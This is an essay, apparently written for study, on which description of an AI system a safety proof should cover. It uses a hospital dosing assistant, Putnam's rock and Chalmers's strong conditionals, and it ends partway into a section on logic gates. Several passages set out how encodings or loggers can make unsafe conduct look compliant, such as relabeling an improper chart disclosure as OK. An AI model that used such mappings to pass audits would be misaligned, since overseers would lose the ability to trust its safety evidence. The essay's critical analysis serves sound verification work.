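# Which description of an AI system's behavior should safety verification quantify over

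## What a safety proof says and what it is relative to

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system, usually a computer program or an electronic circuit, has a stated property. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs someone tried, a proof covers every case that fits a formal description, including cases nobody thought of. Some researchers therefore want proofs as evidence that AI systems are safe. But people write the description, and they decide which events count as the system's actions, how much of its surroundings to include and which results to record. A system can comply with its description in every case and still cause a kind of harm that the description leaves out. Researchers therefore need to ask which description a proof should cover before asking how to find the proof.

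Correctness proofs for programs are about as old as the electronic computer. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, credits Alan Turing and John von Neumann with proofs for small programs, Turing's in 1948, by a technique that Robert Floyd generalized in 1967. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988, in a paper republished as *Program Verification* (2001), that the whole enterprise rests on a category error. As Paulson (2025) recounts in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Fetzer reasoned that theorems concern abstract objects and hold without any observation of the world, while only observation can show what a physical machine will do. He concluded that a theorem about a program in the abstract cannot guarantee what happens when a machine executes it. Paulson answers that this defeats only someone who thinks verification makes testing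 unnecessary, and that physicists also prove theorems about models and use them to make predictions. Fetzer is still right that a theorem about a program needs a second claim beside it, about how the machine relates to the description, but one can state that claim exactly and look for evidence that it is true.

### The parts of a verification claim

A verification claim has three inputs. The system model is a formal description of what the system can do. The environment model is a formal description of everything outside the system that the proof allows to happen. The property, or specification, is the formal statement that the system must satisfy. Together the two models generate traces, where a trace is one sequence of states or events that the system may go through. The claim is then that for every behavior the environment model permits, and for every trace that results, the property holds.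 With S for the system model, E for the environment model and φ for the property:

∀ e ∈ E, ∀ t ∈ Traces(S, e): t satisfies φ

If the claim is false, a verification tool will typically produce a counterexample, a trace on which φ fails. Many safety properties have the form "the system never reaches a bad state", and for these φ only needs to specify the set of bad states.

The words "for every" in a safety proof range only over what the two models contain. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, opens with a case from October 5, 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. The people who assessed the threat found an attack implausible, and nobody launched a counter-attack. Smith sees no reason to think that a proof of correctness would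 have exposed the problem, because the designers would have written both the program and its specification in terms of the same model of the sky, which left out the moon. On Smith's account, a proof establishes that two formal descriptions agree with each other. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

### Actions, contexts and consequences

The encoding maps real events and states to the symbols, variables or traces of a proof. It involves separate choices about actions, contexts and consequences, and an engineer can get one right and another wrong.

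Suppose a hospital's AI assistant reads patients' charts and orders a drug, and no patient may receive more than 10 mg of it in any 24 hours. The model used in a safety proof could represent the assistant's action as the text it generates, a call to the ordering software, an order that the pharmacy accepts, or a dose that reaches the patient. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, places the widest boundary that stays within computation at the point where the program's output goes to the machinery that carries it out. A boundary further out requires predicting physical effects.

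Context is whatever the property takes into account besides the action, such as earlier orders, the patient's weight, or drugs from another ward. In Jilk's formalism, an agent receives an input and produces an output in each cycle, and a rule of conduct is a set of permitted histories of inputs and outputs. Jilk uses whole histories because a rule over outputs alone could not permit an action in some circumstances and forbid it in others. A rule that ignores context is a special case in which the rest of the history makes no difference.

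For consequences, the engineer must decide what to record after the action, such as the milligrams in an order, the total over a day, the concentration in the blood or an injury. Smith also uses drug dosing as an illustration. A designer might treat the absorption rate as proportional to the patient's weight or body surface area, or as a more complicated function of weight, age and sex. All of these models leave things out, because a model that omitted nothing would be too unwieldy to use. The designer can safely omit the patient's taste in music but perhaps not kidney function, and can't tell from the mathematics of the model which omissions are safe.

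### One event, many true descriptions

Philosophers of action have studied a similar problem. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) imagines a person who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson holds that these are four descriptions of one action. Another essay in the book starts the series earlier, with the movement of a finger, and uses Joel Feinberg's term "accordion effect" for the way a description of an act can stretch to include its consequences. The consequences may be unintended, but the person must have done something intentionally. For example, if an officer presses a button expecting a steward to bring tea, and the button fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*, the officer sank the *Bismarck*. An officer who only fell against the button when a wave hit the ship would not count as the agent.

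Elizabeth Anscombe held the same view of actions. In her example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, a man moving his arm up and down at a pump may also be supplying water, doing his job, beating time with the handle and casting an odd shadow on a nearby rock. All of these descriptions may be true of a single action. Philosophers disagree about what that single action is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, some identify it with the visible movement, some with the whole process up to its result, such as a light coming on, and some with an act of trying that precedes the movement. Verification doesn't have to settle this dispute, because on any of these views someone still has to choose which part of the process a symbol in the proof stands for.

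The medication assistant is in the same position as the man at the pump. By writing a record to a database at two in the afternoon, it orders 8 mg of the drug, brings the patient's total for the day to 16 mg, and thereby gives the patient an overdose. The rule "never order more than 10 mg" permits this event, but the rule "never bring the total above 10 mg" forbids it.

Kant held that people may act only on a maxim, a principle of action, that they could at the same time will as a universal law. Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, called this test "useless without stipulations as to what shall count as a relevant description". Someone about to lie can describe the act as a lie, or as a lie in such-and-such circumstances, and the test may condemn it under one description and pass it under the other. Anscombe made the same objection to John Stuart Mill, since nearly any action can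 be described so that it falls under several principles of utility. O'Neill defends Kant in *Acting on Principle*, but found the same problem in decision theory, where the models start by assuming that someone can list all "the options". Schumski (2017), in *The Problem of Relevant Descriptions and the Scope of Moral Principles*, reports little agreement even on how to understand the problem, and proposes giving up the assumption that a universal principle must hold for every instance of the type of action it specifies. Formal verification cannot give up the corresponding assumption, because a safety proof claims that a property holds for every case it covers.

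People can also choose a description to suit the conclusion they want. Bernard Williams and Michael Tanner accused Anscombe herself of this over her distinction between contraception and the rhythm method. Engineers can do the same without meaning to when they keep adjusting a description until the proof succeeds.

Verifiers can use any description that distinguishes harmful outcomes from the rest, as long as the model built on it includes everything that can actually happen. In this respect their task is easier than that of a moral philosopher, who has to find the one relevant description of an act.

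### When a proof transfers to the world

Let W be the set of real states of the system and its surroundings, described in enough detail to determine whether harm has occurred. The subset W₀ contains the starting states, and the subset Harm contains the harmful ones. The notation w → w′ means that the real situation can pass from w to w′ in one step. The formal model has its own set of states M, with starting states M₀, steps m ⇒ m′ and a set of bad states, Bad. The encoding function α maps each real state to a model state.

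The simulation condition is that every step the real system can take has a match in the model, starting states included:

1. If w is in W₀, then α(w) is in M₀.
2. If w → w′, then either α(w) ⇒ α(w′) or α(w) = α(w′).

(The second option in point 2 allows for real changes that the model does not register, such as a nurse closing a door.)

Harm coverage is the condition that every harmful real state goes to a state the model labels bad:

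Harm ⊆ α⁻¹(Bad)

Here α⁻¹(Bad) is the set of all real states that α sends into Bad.

If both conditions hold and the model never reaches Bad, then the real system never reaches Harm. Suppose it did, through a sequence w₀ → w₁ → … → wₙ with wₙ in Harm. By point 1, α(w₀) is a starting state of the model. By point 2, each real step either has a matching model step or leaves the model state unchanged, so the model can reach α(wₙ). By harm coverage, α(wₙ) is in Bad. This contradicts the proof that the model never reaches Bad.

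The argument holds in only one direction, because a model may contain steps that never happen in reality. A tool can then report a counterexample that no patient will ever encounter. Such a false alarm wastes time but does not make a proof unsound.

The difficulty is to satisfy both conditions with a model for which the proof still succeeds. Either condition is easy to satisfy if one gives up something else. Mapping every real state to a single harmless model state satisfies the simulation condition, but harm coverage then fails if any harm is possible. Labeling every model state bad satisfies harm coverage but leaves nothing to prove. If the model can move from any state to any other, it matches whatever the real system does, but the proof fails because the model can reach Bad.

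They also need different evidence. The simulation condition does not mention harm, so someone could show that a chip executes a program perfectly, and that the surroundings behave exactly as the environment model describes, without learning whether the bad states include all the harmful ones. Fetzer's objection and most philosophical accounts of what it is for a physical system to implement a computation concern the simulation condition. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a paper on computers that control physical equipment, similarly distinguishes abstract guarantees, which concern a model, from operational guarantees, which concern the real system. Assumptions connect the two. A common one is that the data a system encounters in use follow the same distribution as its training and calibration data. If the assumptions fail, the abstract guarantee is still a theorem about the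 model, but it no longer applies to the equipment.

### Three orders of 8 mg

Suppose that the assistant orders 8 mg at 08:00, 14:00 and 20:00, and that the patient receives each dose immediately. For this example, a state counts as harmful if the patient has received more than 10 mg in the past 24 hours, though exceeding a limit may not be the same as being harmed. One engineer encodes the limit as "each order is at most 10 mg", so the model state is the size of the latest order. Another encodes it as a limit on the running 24-hour total.

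| Time | Order | Amount received in past 24 hours | Model state: latest order | Model state: running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 8 mg | 8 mg | 8, allowed | 8, allowed |
| 14:00 | 8 mg | 16 mg | 8, allowed | 16, bad |
| 20:00 | 8 mg | 24 mg | 8, allowed | 24, bad |

The proof is short if the model's state is just the latest order. The assistant's code rejects any order above 10 mg, so no trace contains one. The simulation condition holds because every order appears in the model. Harm coverage fails because the patient has had a harmful total of 16 mg at 14:00, but α maps that state to 8, the latest order, which the model allows. The theorem is still true when the total reaches 24 mg by evening, because it covers only the size of each order.

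With the running total as the state, the same assistant fails verification, and the tool can return the first two orders as a counterexample. The programmer then changes the code so that, when the total is t, the assistant refuses an order of d if t + d exceeds 10. The new proof is by induction. The total starts at 0, an accepted order leaves it at 10 or below, and between orders it can only fall as old doses drop out of the window. The assistant now accepts the 08:00 order and refuses the other two.

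If a second doctor, who prescribes on paper, gives the patient 6 mg at 10:00, the real total goes from 8 to 14. In the environment model, all prescriptions go through the assistant, which would have refused 6 mg at that point. The model therefore has no step from 8 to 14, and the simulation condition fails. Harm coverage still holds because 14 is a bad state. A similar failure occurs at the start if the patient took 5 mg at home before admission, since the model begins at 0.

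Which condition fails depends on which total α uses. If α uses the sum in the assistant's own log rather than the amount in the patient, that total stays at 8 when the doctor gives a dose. The model is then missing no step, so the simulation condition holds. But α maps a patient with 14 mg to the state 8, so harm coverage fails. An engineer who checks only one of the conditions can miss the doctor's dose.

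Adding the doctor to the environment model corrects the description, but the proof then fails, because no assistant can keep the total under 10 mg if someone else may give any dose at any time. The hospital can route all prescriptions through one record that blocks excess orders, and verify that arrangement. Otherwise it must settle for a weaker property, such as that the assistant never orders a dose that would itself take the total over the limit. Even this requires the assistant to see the doctor's orders.

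### Vacuous results and misleading results

A result is vacuous if the property would hold whatever the system did in the respect that matters. For example, "The running total never falls below 0 mg" holds of every assistant, including one that orders a gram an hour, because doses are never negative. A message headed *Fetzer* on the System Safety mailing list gives the extreme case, in which the specification is logically equivalent to TRUE and a single inference proves that any program meets it. The message uses this case to show, against Fetzer, that verification is at least possible, and adds that one must also check that the specification is correct.

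A vacuous proof is harder to spot when the property it proves has a reassuring name. Jilk describes an agent containing a smaller agent whose only outputs are G, for "will choose a good action", and B, for "will choose a bad action". The developers build the inner agent to always output G, which makes it easy to prove that it does. They can then say the agent has provably good intentions, but the proof doesn't constrain what the whole agent does, because the code outside the inner agent determines that. Similarly, proving that a hospital module stamps every order "dose checked" wouldn't show that the doses are safe.

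Sometimes the environment model alone is enough to prove safety. Suppose the infusion pump stops by itself after delivering 10 mg in any 24 hours, and the patient has no other source of the drug. Then the total stays within the limit whatever the assistant does. If the real pump behaves this way, both transfer conditions can hold and the patient is safe from this overdose. But the proof gives no reason to trust the assistant, and the guarantee no longer applies if the hospital switches to a different pump.

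A misleading result constrains the system but leaves the harm it was meant to exclude possible. The limit of 10 mg on each order, for example, rules out a 12 mg order, but a busy reader could easily mistake it for the hospital's daily limit, which is also 10 mg. Smith gives an arithmetical example in which a program has to factor a number C, and its specification requires two numbers A and B with A × B = C. The program returns 1 and C for every input, which provably meets the specification. The programmer then rules out 1 as an answer, but a program that returns −1 and −14 for 14 meets the new version. Neither version is vacuous, since a program that returned 3 and 5 for 14 would fail both.

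Computer scientists have mechanical tests that catch many vacuous results, for example by changing part of the model and checking whether the property still holds. A misleading result passes such tests. The model with one order as its state has no internal fault, so someone has to compare it with the patient to find what is wrong.

### Evidence for the two conditions

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, distinguishes four levels, with a substantial gap between each and the next: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. Engineers have made the most progress on the gap between a formal model and the machine that runs the program. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) presents a verification tool for industrial controllers on cheap open hardware and includes an explicit argument for the simulation condition, which requires that the model can reach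 every state the device can reach. The argument assumes, without proof, that the description of the hardware is faithful. To meet the condition, the tool reproduces the device's arithmetic at its actual word width, replaces hard-to-analyze functions with looser versions that allow more outputs, and excludes only inputs that the device never produces. It can also run the same program on an idealized model. If the program is safe there but unsafe at the device's word width, it has a defect that the idealization was hiding.

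The rest of the environment is harder to check. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) reports on the verification of existing software that depends on an outside service. The researchers could mechanically compare their model of the code with recorded traces, but they had no equivalent check for their model of the environment, even though the verdict depended on it. They cited source lines for every action in the environment model and reproduced three of the predicted faults by running the unmodified code. These checks cannot expose cases where the model, the code and the emulator agree with each other but not with reality. Testing against the service's own sandbox revealed one such defect.

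Verified software is still tested, for related reasons. Paulson asked Gerwin Klein how developers test seL4, an operating system kernel whose functions all have proofs. They test code that the proofs assume is correct, configurations that the proofs do not cover, and timing. They also test verified code to confirm that its interface is what the designers intended, which checks whether they described the right thing. Paulson adds that the evidence suggests people do not find bugs in verified code, and mentions a study of C compilers that found bugs in the unverified parts of one called CompCert.

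*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), on AI agents that write software, identifies proof checking within a formal system as one setting where the gap between model and world practically disappears. There, the formal rules define the relevant world. No formal rules define a hospital in this way, so an AI system's record at producing machine-checked mathematics is weak evidence about its record in patient care.

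The evidence is thinnest for harm coverage. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (2026), on software as a medical device, lists three gaps that remain after a proof: properties nobody thought to state, assumptions about hardware and environment, and the argument that connects a model to the software. The first belongs to harm coverage and the other two to the simulation condition. The paper defends proof on the ground that whatever remains unproven is now named, so a manufacturer can record it in the safety file and people can argue about it. This is a fair defense for recorded assumptions, but it does not help with properties nobody thought to state, because a manufacturer cannot record them.

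Smith's example is a contract for refrigerators. The buyer specifies an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, a maximum power consumption, a price and a volume, but does not think to add that the refrigerator should not throw projectiles across the kitchen. People fill such gaps with common sense, and a supplier who exploited them would lose the customer. A proof, however, shows only that the system meets the written specification. With most products, people eventually discover the missing clauses through use. Smith was writing about missile defense, which nobody could test under real conditions even once, so the argument that the specification covers the harm has to be right before the system is used.

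## Putnam's rock and the mapping under which anything runs any program

A safety proof applies to the physical world only through an encoding, and logic does not restrict which encoding people choose. According to triviality arguments in the philosophy of mind, almost any physical object runs almost any program under a suitable mapping. Philosophers used these arguments against the view that anything running the right program has a mind. If a rock runs every program, anyone who holds that view must accept that rocks have minds or abandon the view. The arguments also matter for verification, because "this object runs that program" and "this machine satisfies that model" both depend on a mapping from physical states to symbols.

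Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, traces an early version of the idea to Ian Hinckfuss, who pointed out in the 1970s that a bucket of water in the sun has the functional organization of a human being if its states are suitably grouped. Hilary Putnam turned the idea into a theorem in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, quotes Putnam's construction at length and gives the analysis that most later writers start from.

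### The rock from 12:00 to 12:07

A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a table that gives the next state for each one. The simplest kind is inputless, meaning that nothing from outside affects which state comes next. Putnam's argument that a rock implements such a machine has four steps:

1. Divide the period from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute intervals.
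2. Let s₁ be the set of all the exact physical states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation and gravity from some natural clock keep reaching it. The seven sets therefore do not overlap.
3. Choose an automaton. Putnam's example alternates between states A and B, so over seven steps it must go through ABABABA.
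4. Define the physical state a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and the physical state b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". Map a to A and b to B.

Between 12:00 and 12:07 the rock goes through abababa, which the mapping turns into ABABABA. The same method works for other objects and other automata. For a machine that goes through ABCABCA, one would define a as "s₁ or s₄ or s₇", b as "s₂ or s₅" and c as "s₃ or s₆". Putnam concluded that every ordinary open system, meaning one that its surroundings can affect, implements every finite-state automaton without inputs.

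John Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind his desk. He argued that some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the word processor WordStar, so the wall is running WordStar, and a big enough wall is running every program. Searle offered no proof, but Shagrir reports that Copeland supplied one in 1996 for any object with enough distinguishable parts, provided that the computer's registers may occupy different parts of the object at different times.

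Nobody has found an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would exclude "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇". Chalmers therefore does not rely on the common first objection that it is not a real physical state. *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (Sprevak, 2012) adds that accepted physical states are often disjunctions too. Very many arrangements of particles can produce a given electric charge, and a desktop computer can hold the same data in different components at different times.

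### One trace is not the whole automaton

Chalmers grants that the rock goes through abababa. He objects that implementing an automaton takes more than going through the right sequence once. He reads each entry in the automaton's table as a strong conditional, a claim about what the system would do if it were in a given state, whether or not it ever is. The entry A → B then requires that the rock would go on to b however it had reached a.

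Putnam's mapping does not meet this requirement even for the transitions the rock makes. The rock is open to its surroundings, and slightly different radiation at 12:03 could have pushed it into a state outside all seven sets. Putnam argued that a mathematically omniscient being could work out the rock's later states from its state at one moment and the conditions at its boundary during the later minutes. Chalmers rules out using those later conditions, because the state in one interval is supposed to determine the state in the next without information from that next interval.

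The mapping also leaves out transitions that the rock never makes. Suppose the automaton's table also contains C → D and D → C, a separate loop that the machine would follow if started in C. Putnam's construction assigns no physical state to C or D. One could pick unused states of the rock for them, but there is no reason to expect the rock to pass from one to the other. If "whenever the rock is in C, it is next in D" only summarizes what happened between 12:00 and 12:07, it is true because the rock was never in C. Chalmers calls this vacuous satisfaction, and it is why he insists on the stronger reading.

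The rock therefore reproduces only one trace of the automaton, a point Chalmers credits to Joseph O'Rourke. Putnam had expected roughly this objection. He replied that counterfactual claims depend on which possible worlds are most similar to ours, and that similarity between worlds is too vague to explain anything. Chalmers answers that strong conditionals do not rely on similarity, because they require the transition to occur in all situations, or nearly all, as a law of nature would.

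In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) retreats to the claim that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of a given automaton running a given program on a given input. This objection does not apply to that claim, and Bishop thinks the claim is enough to show that no functional account can explain feelings or visual experiences. His conclusion depends on whether conscious experience can depend on what a system would have done but didn't, which philosophers dispute. There is no such dispute in verification, because a proof is meant to cover what the system would do with other inputs.

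### A clock, a dial and a recording

Chalmers then shows that his own objection is easy to get around for inputless automata. The object needs a clock, a part that reliably goes through a sequence of distinct states whatever happens around it. It also needs a dial, a part that can be set to any of many positions and then stays there. Most physical systems contain both (marks on a rock can serve as a dial), and Sprevak notes that one can always attach a wristwatch.

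For the automaton with the two loops A → B → A and C → D → C, the mapping is as follows.

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

On the actual run, the dial is at 1 and the object goes through ABAB. If someone had set the dial to 2, it would have gone through CDCD. Every strong conditional now holds, because the clock advances reliably and the dial doesn't move. The only exception is at the last tick, which has no successor, and Chalmers removes it by assuming a clock that never runs out of states. So every system with a clock and a dial implements every inputless automaton.

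Chalmers attributes Putnam's result to his use of automata without inputs. The states of such an automaton can only form unbranching paths that end in loops, and a clock with a dial has enough structure to implement them. A wind-up toy or a videotape of someone's life could go through the same sequence of states as the person, but neither would respond if something different happened.

When an automaton takes inputs, its next state depends on its present state and the input, and it may also produce an output. Putnam agreed that his theorem does not extend to this case, because a system must at least have suitable inputs and outputs. He claimed instead that any system with the right input-output behavior implements every automaton with that behavior. Chalmers illustrates the consequences of this claim with two machines. One outputs zero whatever number it receives. The other does a long calculation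 to determine whether the number is prime, outputting zero at each step, and then outputs zero whether or not it is prime. Their behavior is identical, but hardly anyone would say that a device built as the first machine is also testing for primes.

A clock and a dial no longer suffice, because the clock advances in the same way for every input, while the automaton may have to go to different states. Adding an input memory restores the result. An input memory is any part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, such as a tape that records them all. The mapping sends each recorded sequence to the state the automaton would be in after receiving it. Repeating the construction with the dial at other positions covers the states that the automaton cannot reach from its starting point. No two histories share a physical state, so the mapping never has to send one physical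 state to two automaton states. All the strong conditionals therefore hold, including those for inputs that never arrive.

It follows that the zero machine with a tape recorder and a dial implements the prime tester. Chalmers calls this counterintuitive but accepts it. It would also mean that any two people who behave alike run the same automaton, as long as each carries a video camera and a dial.

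### Machines with parts

Chalmers's remedy is the combinatorial state automaton, in which a state is a list of components [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]. Its table gives each component's next value as a function of the input and all the present values. To implement it, a physical system must have a separate region for each component, and the strong conditionals must hold for every combination of component values.

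An input memory in each region does not meet this demand. Suppose three regions hold the strings a, b and c, and on input I they become aI, bI and cI. The first region's next string depends only on a, but the automaton will usually require its next value to depend on b and c too. If b had been b′, the mapping would give the wrong result. The strings can work only if each region records all three, so that [a, b, c] becomes [abcI, abcI, abcI]. Each string then at least triples in length at every step. After 100 steps it has grown by a factor of at least 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, and the system soon becomes larger than the known universe.

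Chalmers concludes that no physically possible system implements a complex combinatorial automaton by this trick. He leaves two problems open. The exploding system is still logically possible, and he thinks a better definition would exclude it, perhaps by requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition. The requirement of separate regions may also be too strict, because computers with virtual memory move data around while the program's variables stay the same.

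### Does the remedy work?

Shagrir thinks Chalmers's account, perhaps with some modifications, largely succeeds against the strongest triviality claims, but Sprevak disagrees. He points out that a list of component values S₁, S₂, S₃, … can be encoded as the single number 2^S₁ × 3^S₂ × 5^S₃ × …, with one prime for each component. An automaton whose states are these numbers has the same transitions as the combinatorial one, so writing states as lists doesn't by itself make implementation harder. The added difficulty comes entirely from requiring components to correspond to independent parts of the object, and Sprevak argues that separate regions are the wrong test of independence. They aren't necessary, since independent AM radio signals at different frequencies can pass through the same space. He thinks they aren't sufficient either, because one can divide an object into regions that share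 borders, apply Putnam's theorem to each one, and treat whatever crosses the borders as inputs and outputs.

This last argument is weaker than the others because it relies on what the regions actually do. Sprevak says only that adding the counterfactual conditions would not be hard, but those conditions made the strings in Chalmers's example explode. Sprevak still thinks independence is the right idea, and prefers to explain it by what the parts represent. This is one of several semantic, mechanistic and pluralist ways of narrowing down what a system computes.

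*Implementation and Interpretation* (Williams, 2023) sets out Peter Godfrey-Smith's doubt about mapping accounts, which concerns the boundary of the system. He argues that every system has a transducer layer, which turns physical impacts into a form the rest of the system can use and turns the results back into actions. Adding a sufficiently elaborate transducer layer to a bucket of water would give the whole the input-output behavior of a human being. Under a mapping account, the bucket would then have a human being's functional organization and, for a functionalist, a mind. But two systems that differ only in their transducers should either both have minds or both lack them, so the ordinary bucket would already have had a mind. Godfrey-Smith takes this absurd result to show that a mapping is too weak a requirement.

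Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, accepts that the bucket runs whatever program one likes but denies that this matters. It would matter only if running the right program were enough for having a mind, and he sees no scientific reason to believe that. A science of the mind aims to explain behavior such as conversation, which the bucket doesn't exhibit. When engineers describe a vending machine as an automaton, they require that "coin" stand for real coins and "can of Coke" for real cans. Schweizer argues that these restrictions come from human purposes and reveal nothing deep about computation. Relying on human purposes is a problem for a theory of mind, but not for verification, where people already know which outcomes they want to prevent.

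Defenders of strong conditionals can also answer by counting the transition tables a device could implement. Consider a device with ten states and two possible inputs, and suppose everyone agrees on how to label the inputs. An automaton of that size has a table with 20 entries, one for each pair of state and input. Each entry can be any of ten states, so there are 10²⁰ possible tables. A mapping from the device onto ten formal states must pair them one to one, and there are 3,628,800 ways to do this. Once the mapping is chosen, the device's own transitions determine the whole table. Strong conditionals therefore rule out all but about one table in 27 trillion, and the remaining tables describe the same machine with its states renamed.

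The share stays small only while the automaton is about as large as the device. Over its first 20 inputs, an input memory can be in any of more than two million states, far more than the automaton has, so the count does not exclude it. The count also won't satisfy a philosopher who wants each object to run exactly one computation, or nearly so, because the states of a large object can be grouped in a great many ways. Still, it shows that saying a device satisfies a given automaton's strong conditionals can be a substantial claim about the device.

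In *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, Manheim (2024) argues that mapping the rock's states to a program's steps requires first finding out what the steps are, which means running the program somewhere else. Consecutive integers would serve as well as the rock, with step N paired with the number N. Manheim concludes that the computation takes place where someone constructs the mapping. Commenters on the post objected that this gives a reason to reject some mappings but does not settle which physical systems compute, and Manheim conceded that "refuting" may be too strong. Even so, when constructing the mapping takes as much work as computing the result, the object contributes almost nothing to the computation.

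### A log in which every state is acceptable

Williams distinguishes the worry that too many objects implement some computational structure from the worry that one object can count as performing every computation. Safety engineers face something like the second worry, since they have one system and must decide how to describe what it does. The philosophers in this debate wrote about minds and programs, so the following extension to safety rules is an inference from their arguments, not a published result.

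Suppose a hospital's AI assistant must not disclose a patient's chart to anyone outside the care team. Its log records one state for each of the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07. An auditor labels each state OK or BAD, and the assistant has complied if every label is OK.

| Time | What the assistant does | Label by the rule | Label chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Opens the chart | OK | OK |
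| 12:01 | Reads the test results | OK | OK |
| 12:02 | Checks for drug interactions | OK | OK |
| 12:03 | Drafts a prescription | OK | OK |
| 12:04 | Emails the chart to the patient's employer | BAD | OK |
| 12:05 | Sends the prescription to the pharmacy | OK | OK |
| 12:06 | Closes the chart | OK | OK |

In the last column, the auditor does what Putnam did with the rock and defines the label OK as the disjunction of all seven states, including the disclosure at 12:04, so "always compliant" is true under this mapping.

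More demanding rules are just as easy to satisfy this way. Let the log be w₁, w₂, …, wₙ with no state repeated, and let φ be any rule that at least one sequence of n symbols m₁, m₂, …, mₙ satisfies. The encoding α(wᵢ) = mᵢ for each i turns the log into m₁, m₂, …, mₙ, which satisfies φ. If the rule requires a clinician to approve every message before it is sent, the auditor maps the draft at 12:03 to "approval" and the email at 12:04 to "approved message". The states must be distinct so that α never has to give one state two symbols. Timestamps guarantee this, as the natural clock does in Putnam's argument.

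Like the rock's mapping, this one covers only what happened. It gives no label to an eighth state, so it supports no claim about what the assistant would do tomorrow or with a different patient. The distinction between a trace and an automaton therefore applies to safety too. Even an honestly labeled log shows only that one run complied, and labeling it entry by entry does not establish the simulation condition.

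### Why strong conditionals do not protect a safety claim

The analogy fails here because strong conditionals, which exclude most spurious mappings for complex programs, do not exclude the worst mapping for safety. That mapping sends every real state to a single harmless model state, here OK. Its only strong conditional, OK → OK, is true of the assistant whatever the input and however the surroundings disturb it, and is also true of a rock.

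Chalmers acknowledges that every system implements a one-state automaton. He sees no threat in this, since the programs that might underlie a mind are complex and few objects satisfy their conditionals. But a safety claim creates an incentive to use simpler models, because "never reaches a bad state" becomes easier to prove as the model loses detail, and easiest when the model has one state. The counting reply doesn't solve this problem, because it rules out large automata but not the one-state automaton.

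Chalmers's test for implementation requires that the object be able to make every transition in the automaton's table. The simulation condition requires the reverse, that the model be able to match every transition the object can make. A sound safety model can therefore fail Chalmers's test, and a model that passes it can still be useless for verifying safety.

A safety proof can still be vacuous even if we require the model to have a BAD state and some possible real state to map to it, much as Chalmers requires a mapping to reach every state of the automaton. A dial is enough to meet this requirement. Suppose the assistant's server has an unused switch on its case, which serves as the dial. States with the switch in position 1 map to OK, and those with it in position 2 map to BAD. The model has the transitions OK → OK and BAD → BAD, and both strong conditionals hold because the switch stays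 where it is. The switch starts in position 1, so the assistant provably never reaches BAD, but the result is vacuous because the switch has nothing to do with patients' charts.

Suppose BAD must depend on what the assistant does. An engineer could map a state to BAD whenever the assistant sends a chart to a newspaper, block all newspaper addresses, and prove that the assistant never reaches BAD. This result constrains the assistant's conduct and concerns a real kind of harm. But it would still mislead people who took it to cover disclosure in general, because the email to the employer at 12:04 maps to OK.

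No further condition on transitions would fix this. Like the simulation condition, strong conditionals do not mention harm. If a model and encoding satisfy them, they remain true however the set of bad states is changed, so they cannot detect a wrong choice of bad states. Establishing harm coverage requires comparing the labels with the harm.

Models with parts make some mislabeling harder. If the model has separate components for the sender, recipient and content of a message, and the label depends only on their values, an auditor cannot excuse the email at 12:04 by itself. An auditor who counts the employer as a member of the care team must do so in every state, and a reader can notice the odd entry in the list of recipients. But an engineer can avoid this check by leaving the recipient out of the model or by putting every address into the same category. In practice the encoding is often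 software, such as a logging layer that converts events into records. A logger that writes "routine message" for every email makes them all look compliant, much as Godfrey-Smith's transducer makes the bucket count as running a program.

Schweizer's treatment of the vending machine suggests a better constraint. "Disclosure" in the model must stand for real disclosures, as "coin" stands for real coins. *Computation in Context* (2024) similarly argues that a physical system implements a computation only relative to a labelling scheme, a specific way of viewing the system as computing, and that people can have non-arbitrary reasons for using a particular scheme. In safety, those reasons are the harms people want to prevent.

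Manheim's question of who did the work also applies to the log, where someone had to see what happened at 12:04 to choose a label that would hide it. The hospital can prevent this by writing down the encoding before the run, in terms that apply to states nobody has yet seen. The encoding could still be wrong, since someone could also write down "everything is OK" in advance. The hospital could therefore ask a privacy officer who has not seen the labels to judge a sample of real situations, then compare the officer's judgments with the labels. A single disclosure that the encoding labels OK would refute harm coverage. If the sample contains no such case, it would support the encoding only for the kinds of situations it includes.

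## One circuit that computes two functions

Chalmers's causal requirements exclude Putnam's mapping of the rock, but some circuits meet all of the requirements under two ordinary mappings and compute a different function under each. *The Indeterminacy of Computation* (Copeland and Shagrir, 2026) calls a physical system computationally indeterminate when it potentially computes several functions and there is no fact of the matter about which one it is computing. The paper lists AI and circuit design among the fields this may affect. A proof about such a circuit uses one mapping, but the equipment connected to the circuit may behave according to the other.

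### Swapping 1 and 0

A logic gate is a circuit that combines signals with two possible values, 0 and 1. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes a gate whose signals are either low (0.2–0.7 volts) or high (1.0–1.5 volts). Its output is high only when both inputs are high.

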